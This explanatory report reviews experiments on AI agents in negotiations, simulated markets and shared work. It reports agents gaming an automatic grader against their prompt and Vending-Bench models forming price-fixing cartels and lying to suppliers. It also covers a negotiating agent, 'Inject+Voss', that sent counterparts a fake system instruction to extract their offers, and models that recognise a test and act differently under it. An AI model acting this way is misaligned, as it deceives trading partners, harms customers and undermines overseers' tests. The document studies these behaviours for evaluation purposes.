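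| Metric | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Negotiations that end in a deal | Whether a deal made sense |
| Share of surplus | One side's gain divided by the total gain | Negotiations that failed |
| Efficiency | Surplus achieved divided by the largest possible surplus | Who received it |
| Breaches of the principal's limits | Deals worse for the principal than walking away | How the counterpart obtained them |
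| False statements about one's own position | Such statements per message or per negotiation | Whether anyone believed them |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | The other side's rating afterwards | Whether the other side was fooled |

The share of surplus is easy to misread when it leaves out failed negotiations. An agent that takes 80 percent of the surplus but reaches a deal only half the time averages 40 percent over all its negotiations. An agent that takes 50 percent and reaches a deal 95 percent of the time averages 47.5 percent.

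### Fifteen thousand price negotiations

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 in sales like this one. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings. A deal could benefit both sides in 400 of the listings but not in the other 200. The seller named the first price, and the agents then took turns for up to ten rounds. They made binding offers through a separate software command, which distinguished offers from prices mentioned in conversation.

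The table gives percentages for the 400 listings where a good deal was possible. The last two columns show the share of surplus multiplied by the agreement rate.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Buyer, counting failures | Seller, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2 | 77.0 | 46.3 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 72.6 | 43.4 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 33.1 | 45.7 |
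| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 57.7 | 32.1 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 57.6 | 21.0 | 54.7 |

Sellers took 63 percent of the surplus on average, so a model tested only as a seller would look stronger than it is. Naming the first price probably helped them, and the product data may have helped too. The agents could look up past prices, and the experimenters always set the seller's limit below the lowest of these, so any price in the past range gave the seller a gain.

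OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum as a seller, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. With a minimum of $60, o3 would open at about $182 and the others at $118 to $128. In each round, o3 then gave up an average of 55 percent of the remaining gap between its offer and its minimum, so its next offers would be about $115 and $85. Despite the high opening, it reached agreement in 95.6 percent of these negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it had the smallest share of the surplus and the lowest agreement rate (86.4 percent). When it bought from o3, it kept only 11.6 percent of the surplus. In the $40 example, it would pay $95.36.

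Bergemann and colleagues conclude that accommodating buyers do badly on both measures. But their evidence comes mainly from one model, which may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to its concessions.

### Agents that accept a loss

Where a good deal was possible, every model breached its own limit in less than 1 percent of negotiations. Sellers had more trouble with the 200 listings where no good deal was possible. On these, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 2.3 percent of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.9 percent, averaged over five buyers. When the buyer was o3, the rates were 11.5 and 9.5 percent. These are five times the averages, so all of these breaches must have happened against o3. Testing GPT-4.1 against only the other four buyers would have shown no breaches in 800 negotiations, although it had 23 in 200 against o3.

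Overspending was rarer, with no model exceeding its limit as a buyer in more than 0.4 percent of these negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that o3 pressured weaker sellers into bad deals, but they did not measure honesty, so o3 may also have misled those sellers.

In this setting, ordinary code could have prevented the breaches. The harness had the agent's limit and received each acceptance as a command, so it could have rejected any price beyond the limit. Such a check is harder to build when a deal has many terms and the principal has not said exactly what each is worth.

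### What warmth and dominance predicted

Bergemann and colleagues varied the model and gave every agent the same prompt template. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025, published in PNAS in 2026), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues instead varied the prompts. They ran a competition at MIT, inspired by Axelrod's tournaments, in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that ran on the same model. The agents held 180,098 negotiations, some over the price of a table or chair and others over several terms of a rental or employment contract.

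GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pursuit of one's own interests). The researchers then estimated how each trait related to the results when the other stayed the same:

outcome = a + b × warmth + c × dominance + error

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Less often |
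| Value claimed in price negotiations | More | More |
| Points in contract negotiations | More | No significant effect |
| Points in contract negotiations that reached a deal | Fewer | More |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher | No significant effect |

Warm agents earned fewer points per contract deal but more points overall because they reached more deals. The evidence that dominance caused deadlock is weaker, since Vaccaro and colleagues also write that dominance significantly affected only how much value agents claimed.

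MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics, and so many counterparts walked away that it also struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible. It reached deals, claimed value and left its counterparts satisfied.

Participants wrote their own prompts, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other respects. Adding a friendly paragraph to randomly selected prompts would be a stronger test. AI ratings measured the counterparts' satisfaction and correlated at 0.58 with human ratings. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating anyway.

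These results are consistent with the success of o3's high opening prices, because warmth is mainly about tone and a friendly agent can still open high. Gemini 2.5 Flash's weakness as a buyer was raising its offers too quickly, which is different from being polite.

### PieArena and the business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured honesty and accuracy as well as negotiation results. Its scenarios came from a business school's negotiation course, and 13 models played one another in three of them. In one, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of clearing storm debris. In another, the two sides negotiate a job offer with seven terms. In the third, a scientist licenses a compound to a company for an upfront payment and a bonus due only if regulators approve the compound.

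In the licence negotiation, the two sides can create surplus because they disagree about the chance of approval. If the scientist puts it at 60 percent and the company at 20 percent, a $10 million bonus paid on approval has an expected value of $6 million to the scientist but an expected cost of only $2 million to the company. Both gain by their own estimates, although at least one estimate must be wrong.

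A judge model compared each agent's messages with its private instructions and counted three kinds of lie: invented facts, false claims about the agent's own limits or circumstances, and false claims about the rules. Another judge prompt scored each agent's reputation from 0 to 100, based on how suitable it seemed for repeat business. The software checked whether the agent had calculated its own payoff correctly and reported the deal in the required format. The table covers eight of the models without extra planning tools.

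| Model | Share of surplus | Lies per 100 messages | Payoff calculated correctly | Format followed | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 22.6 | 99.6% | 98.6% | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7% | 39.9 | 94.6% | 98.8% | 63.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% | 26.8 | 83.0% | 68.3% | 63.2 |
| Grok 4 | 52.1% | 11.3 | 93.5% | 100% | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.2% | 33.9 | 100% | 100% | 64.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 32.9 | 5.4% | 98.6% | 62.6 |
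| Grok 3 Mini | 44.9% | 5.8 | 80.6% | 100% | 56.4 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 40.3% | 22.6 | 44.8% | 78.1% | 56.6 |

Zhu and colleagues report that agents that lied more than their counterparts took a larger share of the surplus, but the effect was small. One extra lie per message was associated with a gain of 3.23 percentage points, so a gap as large as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 (0.29 lies per message) would correspond to less than 1 point. Agents with better reputations took smaller shares, but the difference between the models with the highest and lowest average reputations would be only about 2 points.

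Some frequent liars had good reputations. The reputation judge scored the conversation, while the lie judge also had access to the private instructions, so an agent could lie convincingly without damaging its reputation.

How often a model lied depended on the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 23.3 lies per 100 messages in the job and licence negotiations, which covered several terms, and 50.4 in the clean-up negotiation, which covered only price. Gemini 3 Pro told 47.9 in the job and licence negotiations, the highest rate of the 13 models, and 24.0 in the clean-up negotiation, the fourth-lowest.

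The accuracy scores help explain why some agents accepted bad deals. The four models that miscalculated their payoffs most often (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and ERNIE 4.5) were also the four that most often accepted deals worth less to them than walking away. GPT-4.1 did so in 3.2 percent of its job and licence deals, but never when price was the only term being negotiated. The rate rose to 10.4 percent when a set of prompts made it track offers and plan each round.

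Only GPT-5 negotiated with students. It took 60.3 percent of the surplus in 68 deals where it bought a property from them and only the price was negotiable. The students took 53.8 percent in 40 deals over the seven-term job offer, after a semester of lessons and coaching on this kind of problem. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference in the job negotiations, but the margin of error runs from 44.5 to 62.9 percent, so the students could have been well ahead. Both comparisons exclude failed negotiations.

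In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4 percent of the largest possible surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 96.0 percent, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80.0 percent. These averages also exclude failed negotiations, and counting them changes one of the paper's main findings. With the planning prompts, Grok 3's average rose from 85.4 to 96.2 percent, but its valid agreements fell from 19 out of 20 to 15. If each failure counts as zero, its average fell from 81 to 72 percent.

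### Alliances that bind no one

In these negotiations, the agreed terms determine the score. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) instead studied deals that players were free to break. Four players fight over a map of 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions, and only one can win. Players can see only their own territories and those next to them. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages, perhaps to agree not to attack or to ask for troops.

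The researchers ran more than 1,100 games with six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 Mini. In 82 games, a person played against three agents. The "mixed agents" in the table are the six models assigned at random to the same starting positions.

| | People | Mixed agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Conversations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
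| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Conversations with a deceptive message | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable than the agents, but the difference is significant only when people are compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model deceived more often and kept more of its agreements than the mixed agents. An agent can hide its objective while doing exactly what it promised, so keeping its promises doesn't show that it was honest. The researchers detected deception from the agents' private reasoning, which they did not have for people.

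The next experiment tested agents with different prompts from 162 starting positions. Unchanged agents won 22.2 percent of games (36), and agents that couldn't negotiate won 12.3 percent. A prompt to deceive when necessary raised the share of conversations with deception from 21 to 83 percent and the win rate to 32.7 percent (53 games). A prompt to bargain harder and a prompt to seek more support each raised the win rate to 30.9 percent (50 games), only three games fewer than the prompt to deceive.

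### Three ways to earn the same score

An agent can get a high payoff by creating value, taking it from the other side or misleading the other side, and the payoff alone doesn't show which of these happened. In the sale of the component, suppose the agents would normally settle at $80, which gives each side $20. The buyer could raise its gain to $30 in any of these ways.

| What the buyer does | Deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
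|---|---|---|---|
| Adds faster delivery | $85, fast | $30 | $20 |
| Holds out for a lower price | $70, normal | $30 | $10 |
| Claims falsely that it can't pay more than $70 | $70, normal | $30 | $10 |

An experimenter can tell the first case from the other two by the seller's gain, but must see the conversation and know the buyer's private limit to tell those two apart.

The surplus in the property sale was fixed, so GPT-5's advantage over the students came entirely at their expense. In the job negotiation, GPT-5's high efficiency when playing itself shows that the two sides created value. The sellers' losses against o3 could have come from either hard bargaining or deception. Only one player can win the conquest game, so the prompts that raised an agent's win rate could not have raised every player's win rate at once.

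An agent called "Inject+Voss" clearly misled its counterparts. According to MIT Sloan, it sent them what looked like a system instruction to list their offers from first to final, with an assurance that the answers "will not be visible to me". It then used the answers against them. In an earlier analysis of the competition, Vaccaro and colleagues ranked it first for value claimed and in the bottom 4 percent for counterparts' satisfaction. A test that checked only for false statements about the agent's own price limit would have missed this deception, because the lie was about who could read the answers.

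### Whether a bluff counts as deception

In the storm-debris negotiation, one homeowner with a budget of $17,000 offered about $9,500 and said, "That's truly my max." The contractor called $8,875 its absolute bottom line, although it could go down to $7,000. Zhu and colleagues count both statements as lies.

One view is that bluffing about a limit is a legitimate part of bargaining. Experienced negotiators expect it and discount what they hear, and an agent that revealed its true limit would let its principal down. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a competition for negotiating software, plans to score agents in 2027 on how well they deceive their opponents as well as on the deals they make. On this view, a bluff is like a werewolf's denial in the game Werewolf, where everyone knows that some players must lie.

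The opposing view is that the homeowner said something it knew to be false to get a lower price. The bluff helps only if the contractor at least partly believes it. An agent can protect its limit without lying, by declining to reveal it or by saying "I'd like to pay $9,500." Unlike Werewolf players, a company's customers and suppliers have not agreed to play a game.

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the bluff is deception if the contractor believes it, and only attempted deception if the contractor discounts it because bluffing is customary. Rerunning the negotiation without the bluff would show whether it changed the contractor's next offer.

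It would help to report bluffs about a negotiator's limits separately. PieArena's rates combine them with more serious inventions, such as a recruiter's claim that the company's lawyers prohibited a clause that the scenario allowed. A company might accept bluffs from its agent but forbid it to invent legal restrictions. The rates may also include mistakes and harmless improvisation. The judge flagged a job candidate for misstating the market salary, which could have been an error, and a contractor for mentioning high equipment costs that its instructions didn't cover.

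### Deals without consequences

Most of these negotiations end when the agents agree, so an agent that exploits its counterpart never has to deal with that counterpart again. The satisfaction and reputation scores only estimate what a lasting relationship would reveal. "Inject+Voss" might do much worse if its victims could remember it or warn others. The conquest game lets relationships develop over many turns, but they end when somebody wins. None of the four designs lets a buyer leave for a competing seller mid-negotiation, as it could in a market.

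The stakes are also artificial. The MIT participants competed for prizes such as free training, and the students negotiated as part of a course, but no one bought a chair or lost a job. An agent's simulated loss of $1,000 costs its principal nothing. People may bargain differently with their own money, and models that recognise a classroom exercise may lie more freely than they would when negotiating for a real customer.

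In these experiments, enforcement is either perfect or absent. In the price and contract negotiations, the software treats every agreement as carried out, so a supplier can't deliver late or send worse parts. In the conquest game, the only penalty for breaking an agreement is how the other players react. Real contracts fall between these extremes, because a buyer can withhold payment or sue, at some cost. O'Neill and colleagues suggest adding penalties to their game, such as taking troops from players who break a deal. An experimenter could then vary the penalty and measure how large it has to be before an agent keeps its agreements.

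## Market experiments

Unlike a two-party negotiation, a market has competing buyers or sellers, and cooperation between competitors can harm everyone who trades with them. If two sellers agree to keep their prices high and both keep their word, a test that measures only how they treat each other would rate them as cooperative and trustworthy, even though they are fixing prices. A high cooperation score in a market may therefore be a sign of harmful collusion.

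*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulates a market in which this conflict is easy to calculate. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and together they can sell up to 100 units per round. The table shows the results of the market's demand formula at two possible prices, 1.47 and 1.92. The buyers' gain is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay.

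| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 32.7 |
| A charges 1.47, B charges 1.92 | 36.8 | 11.8 | 59.0 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |

For the sellers this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the high price is the cooperative choice. If both choose it, they earn about 23 more in total than if both choose the low price, while the buyers lose about 39. Repetition helps the sellers cooperate, as it does in other prisoner's dilemmas. With these two prices, grim trigger can sustain the high price if the chance of another round is at least 21 percent.

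### The collusion index

To measure how far prices have moved towards the sellers' ideal, an experimenter can rescale them:

collusion index = (observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The competitive price, 1.47 here, is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price, 1.92, is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and the same formula can also be applied to profits.

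When Fish and colleagues ran two copies of GPT-5.2 in this market in February 2026, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79:

(1.79 − 1.47) / (1.92 − 1.47) = 0.71

The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the profit index was only 0.43. Two sellers that both charged exactly 1.79 would have earned about 32.5 each, for a profit index of 0.89. Prices must therefore have varied considerably between sellers, rounds or runs. The median price was 1.72, so some very high prices probably raised the average price, and prices above the monopoly level reduce the sellers' profits too. Reporting both indices is useful because buyers can pay collusive prices without the sellers earning collusive profits.

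### From learning algorithms to language models

Economists studied collusion between pricing programs before language models could set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Calvano and co-authors (2020), who used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices and gradually updates its estimate of what each one earns in the long run. Their programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had instructed them to collude. Fish and colleagues considered Q-learning an unlikely tool for real firms because it needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit the trained programs.

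*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also reviews evidence from real markets. In local German markets with only two petrol retailers, margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had simply helped each firm to price better, one adopter should have been enough to raise margins.

A language model can set prices without first being trained in the market. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, each agent read its production cost, up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a machine, and the two agents could not exchange messages. Each agent was instructed to maximize long-run profit, and the prompt did not mention collusion.

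Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds with GPT-4. The "profit" version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The "undercutting" version encouraged it to explore aggressive options and noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but were substantially higher with the profit version. There, they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

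A third version kept the line about undercutting but added that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory this should weaken collusion, because future punishment matters less. The table gives the averages Fish and colleagues report and the indices calculated from them.

| Model and prompt | Price | Price index | Profit | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, undercutting | 1.689 | 0.49 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
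| GPT-4, undercutting, earlier profit preferred | 1.685 | 0.48 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit | 1.79 | 0.71 | 27.19 | 0.43 |

Telling the agents to prefer early profit made almost no difference to prices. It made their plans 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, perhaps because any mention of the future, even one that plays down its importance, leads the model to write more about the future.

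When a seller with the undercutting prompt competed against one with the profit prompt, it charged less and earned more. Both sellers still priced above the competitive level.

Researchers have found similar behaviour outside this market. A 2025 follow-up by Fish and co-authors found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the market between them. Buyers can collude too, so two purchasing agents could hold down the price they pay a supplier. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, so that under competition each should bid the full value and earn nothing. Each bidder earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value when the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 percent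 when the reminder was that higher bids win more often.

Most of this research involves only two firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that collusion is harder to sustain among more firms, both in theory and in experiments with people. An index of 0.71 for two sellers is therefore a poor predictor of the index for ten.

### Punishment or merely high prices

A seller may charge too much because it misunderstands the market. To check this, Fish and colleagues first had GPT-4 set prices as a monopolist. It found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds in all three runs. None of the other four models they tried did so. When asked, agents with the profit prompt also answered that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. GPT-4's high prices are therefore unlikely to be the result of simple incompetence.

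Economists usually look for something more specific, a strategy in which each seller keeps its price up because a cut would bring retaliation. One test is to see whether an agent's price follows its competitor's:

price = constant + a × own last price + b × competitor's last price

If the agent ignores its competitor, b is zero. A positive b means that the agent lowers its price after its competitor does, and a larger a means that this reduction lasts longer. Fish and colleagues estimated a = 0.484 and b = 0.103 with the profit prompt, and a = 0.280 and b = 0.022 with the undercutting prompt. After a competitor's cut of 0.20, an agent with the profit prompt would lower its own price by about 0.02 in the next round and still be about 0.01 below its usual price in the round after that.

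This resembles a punishment, but a very mild one. If both sellers charge the monopoly price and one drops to 1.72 for a single round, that seller gains about 7 in that round by the demand formula, and the competitor's estimated response costs it about 2 over all later rounds. A seller that knew this would undercut. However, the estimate averages over many small price changes, and a large cut might provoke a much harsher response. The agents may also have been copying a competitor they believed was well informed, which would give a positive b without any threat.

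A more direct test would be to return a finished run to an earlier round, make one seller cut its price sharply, and compare the other seller's next prices with those in the original run.

Fish and colleagues used rewinding to test whether the fear of retaliation affects prices. They replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs, which adds about 0.09 to the collusion index. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain both results, because the experimenters erased them both times and prices moved in opposite directions.

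Concern about price wars therefore contributes to the high prices, but a single implanted sentence accounts for only a small part of them. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. Asking a model about its intentions is even less informative. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

### Marketplaces with agents on both sides

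The pricing experiments use a formula in place of buyers, but in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation, agents act for both consumers and businesses. The agents search for one another, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. The consumers, businesses and money are all artificial. The researchers use the simulation to measure how much welfare the market creates and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. Including the search matters because an agent can negotiate a fair price with one supplier and still miss another that charges less. A buyer that pays $80 for a component it values at $100 gains $20, but it would have gained $40 by finding a supplier that sold the same part for $60.

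In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for real money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

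The market ran in four parallel versions, one real and three only for research. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees didn't know until they had completed a survey that the real version was one of the Opus-only markets.

Employees whose agents ran on Opus made about two more deals than those whose agents ran on Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus, to the same buyer. These estimates imply that if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by only $0.23. Much of what an owner gains from a better agent therefore comes from the other party, although the extra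 deals may create new value.

The employees who lost out did not seem to notice, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the disadvantage. Employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

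Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its chance of selling or on its prices, once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Vaccaro and colleagues did find effects of prompting in their competition, which included some 180,000 negotiations. Anthropic's experiment had 69 volunteers, which could be too few to detect a modest effect. The volunteers were also trading with colleagues, and one told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic notes that agents working for companies may face very different incentives.

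### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. In the Vending-Bench Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Each model acts for a fictional company, and no real money changes hands. In the solo version, the model is told in its prompt that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

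Unlike the pricing agents, the agents in this market can talk to each other, and several did so to fix prices. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel. Outcomes in later rounds varied with which agents were competing.

| Round, 2026 | Competitors | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
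| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

The June result comes from five games in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 would have shown no sign of collusion if no other agent had invited it to collude, so a test should include a competitor that always proposes a cartel. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and a larger share of them concerned coordination.

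Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing price-fixing as "market stabilization", so ignorance of the law does not explain its behavior.

In July, all three competitors were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by Reece (2026). This lowered its margin from 65 to 64 cents and made its machine the cheapest on the street. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. Comparing these counts requires knowing how many agreements each model made, since a model that makes more can break more. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week. Opus 5's average balance from running a machine alone was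 $11,182, which Vending Times (2026) wrongly reports as the highest balance in this contest.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run, a supplier charging it $1.35 per soda refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

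Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up. This rule excludes honest mistakes, which the judges in some negotiation experiments may have counted as lies. It probably also misses some real lies, since a model can mislead without writing down its reasons.

Models could succeed without lying. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, had the highest average balance of any model running a machine alone, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, which lied to suppliers and kept goods they had never charged it for, came second with $14,428.

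### Reliable for whom

The vending machine experiments show why a description of an agent as "reliable" has to specify for whom. The same act can serve the agent's owner, fail its trading partner and help a stranger.

| What the agent does | Its owner | Its trading partner | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a price-fixing agreement | More profit, with a legal risk | A competitor can rely on it | Customers pay more |
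| Secretly undercuts the agreed price | More profit, at least at first | A competitor loses sales | Customers pay less |
| Invents a lower quote from another supplier | Cheaper stock | A supplier gives up margin | The other supplier's prices are misrepresented |
| Refuses a justified refund | Keeps the money | A customer loses out | Honest sellers look more expensive |

When Sol undercut the agreed floor of $2.15, it broke its word but saved its customers a cent a bottle. If agents were scored by how many agreements they broke, Sol would do worse than an agent that kept the cartel going. Experimenters should therefore count price-fixing agreements separately from ordinary ones, such as promises to deliver stock, and treat refusing to join a cartel as the good outcome. Refusing openly is also better than joining and then cheating, because an open refusal deceives nobody.

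Owners need an agent to make good deals within their limits and not create liabilities they don't know about. Trading partners need it to state facts truthfully and keep its lawful promises. Customers, who are often not party to its agreements, need it to set prices independently. Opus 5.5 set prices independently but failed its suppliers, so a single score for trustworthiness would have hidden one of these results.

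Part of the conflict comes from the owner's instructions. An agent told that it will be judged only on its bank balance has a reason to treat every other interest as a cost. A researcher could rerun the same model with a prompt that forbids price-fixing and false quotes, and measure how much profit it loses. If the loss is small, owners have little excuse for omitting the rule, but if it is large, their promises that their agents will behave well deserve less confidence, because breaking them would be profitable.

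In the bike sale, by contrast, no one broke a rule, but even an entirely honest agent can't get the best price for both buyer and seller. Opus got its owner $27 more than Haiku did, and that money came from the buyer.

### What simulated markets leave out

None of the simulated markets has a competition authority. A cartel that is profitable in Vending-Bench could ruin a real business owner through fines and lawsuits, so the simulation overstates what collusion is worth. The owner could not blame the software either. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." An experimenter could add an inspector that sometimes reads the agents' emails and fines them for colluding, then vary the chance of inspection. That would distinguish agents that refuse to collude even when inspection is unlikely from agents that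 hold back only when they are likely to be caught.

An agent's reputation also has no effect outside a single simulation run. A supplier that discovers an invented quote can't warn suppliers in the next run, and a customer who doesn't get a refund can't post a review that hurts the company's other machines. Project Deal differed because the owners would meet at work the next day.

In real markets, participants can also leave and new firms can enter. Customers in Fish and colleagues' experiment can decline to buy, but no third firm can enter to undercut two sellers charging 1.92. The competitors in the Arena share one location for the year and face no new entrants either. Entry and exit are among the main reasons real cartels collapse, so prices that stay high for 300 simulated rounds might not stay high for a month in an open market.

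The models may also treat the test as a simulation with nothing at stake. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In November 2026 the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper describing it. The model interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also bargained weakly and placed small orders, which lost it wholesale discounts. Its conduct in that test is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat a supplier it considered real.

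Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* removes that doubt by having models start businesses that compete for profit in the real world. Customers are free to ignore these businesses, and so far most have. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503.

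## Agents observed on shared work

Agents that write software or do research together usually have no payoff table. Nobody has set what an agent gains by answering a teammate's question or loses by admitting that its code doesn't work, so an experimenter can't label one action "cooperate" and another "defect". Researchers instead work from a log of every message, file and submission, and have to decide which entries count as cooperation.

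### What researchers count

| Measure | Entry in the log | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Help given | An answer, file or fix that another agent can use | Whether the helper chose to share it, and what it was for |
| Cheating copied | A rule broken after a teammate broke it | Whether the agent would have cheated anyway |
| Misconduct reported | A warning, a complaint or a refusal with a reason | Whether the accusation was true, and whether anyone read it |
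| Secrets disclosed | A password or private fact sent to an outsider | Whether the agent knew it was secret |
| Messages exchanged | Number, senders and recipients | Whether the messages changed anything |

All five counts depend on what each agent had the chance to do. An agent that never reports cheating may never have seen any. An agent that refuses every request will keep every secret but get little work done, so an experimenter should score finished tasks and disclosures separately. The finished work isn't enough evidence, because an agent can write a correct program and still send a password to a stranger while writing it.

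### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

In September 2026, Paglieri and co-authors at Google DeepMind described a run in which 100 agents, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved problems. They wanted to see how a large group collaborates and had not set out to test for cheating, according to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*.

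The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and study a shared library, to which the software added every proof that passed an automatic grader. Their prompt prohibited bypassing the grader and stated that any attempt to do so would be rejected with zero credit.

In the first 57 minutes, the group solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the grader, and 27 minutes later the group had "solved" the other 34. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' breakdown of the agents:

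| Group | Share | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the prompt |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it under competitive pressure |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Never learned that the flaw existed |

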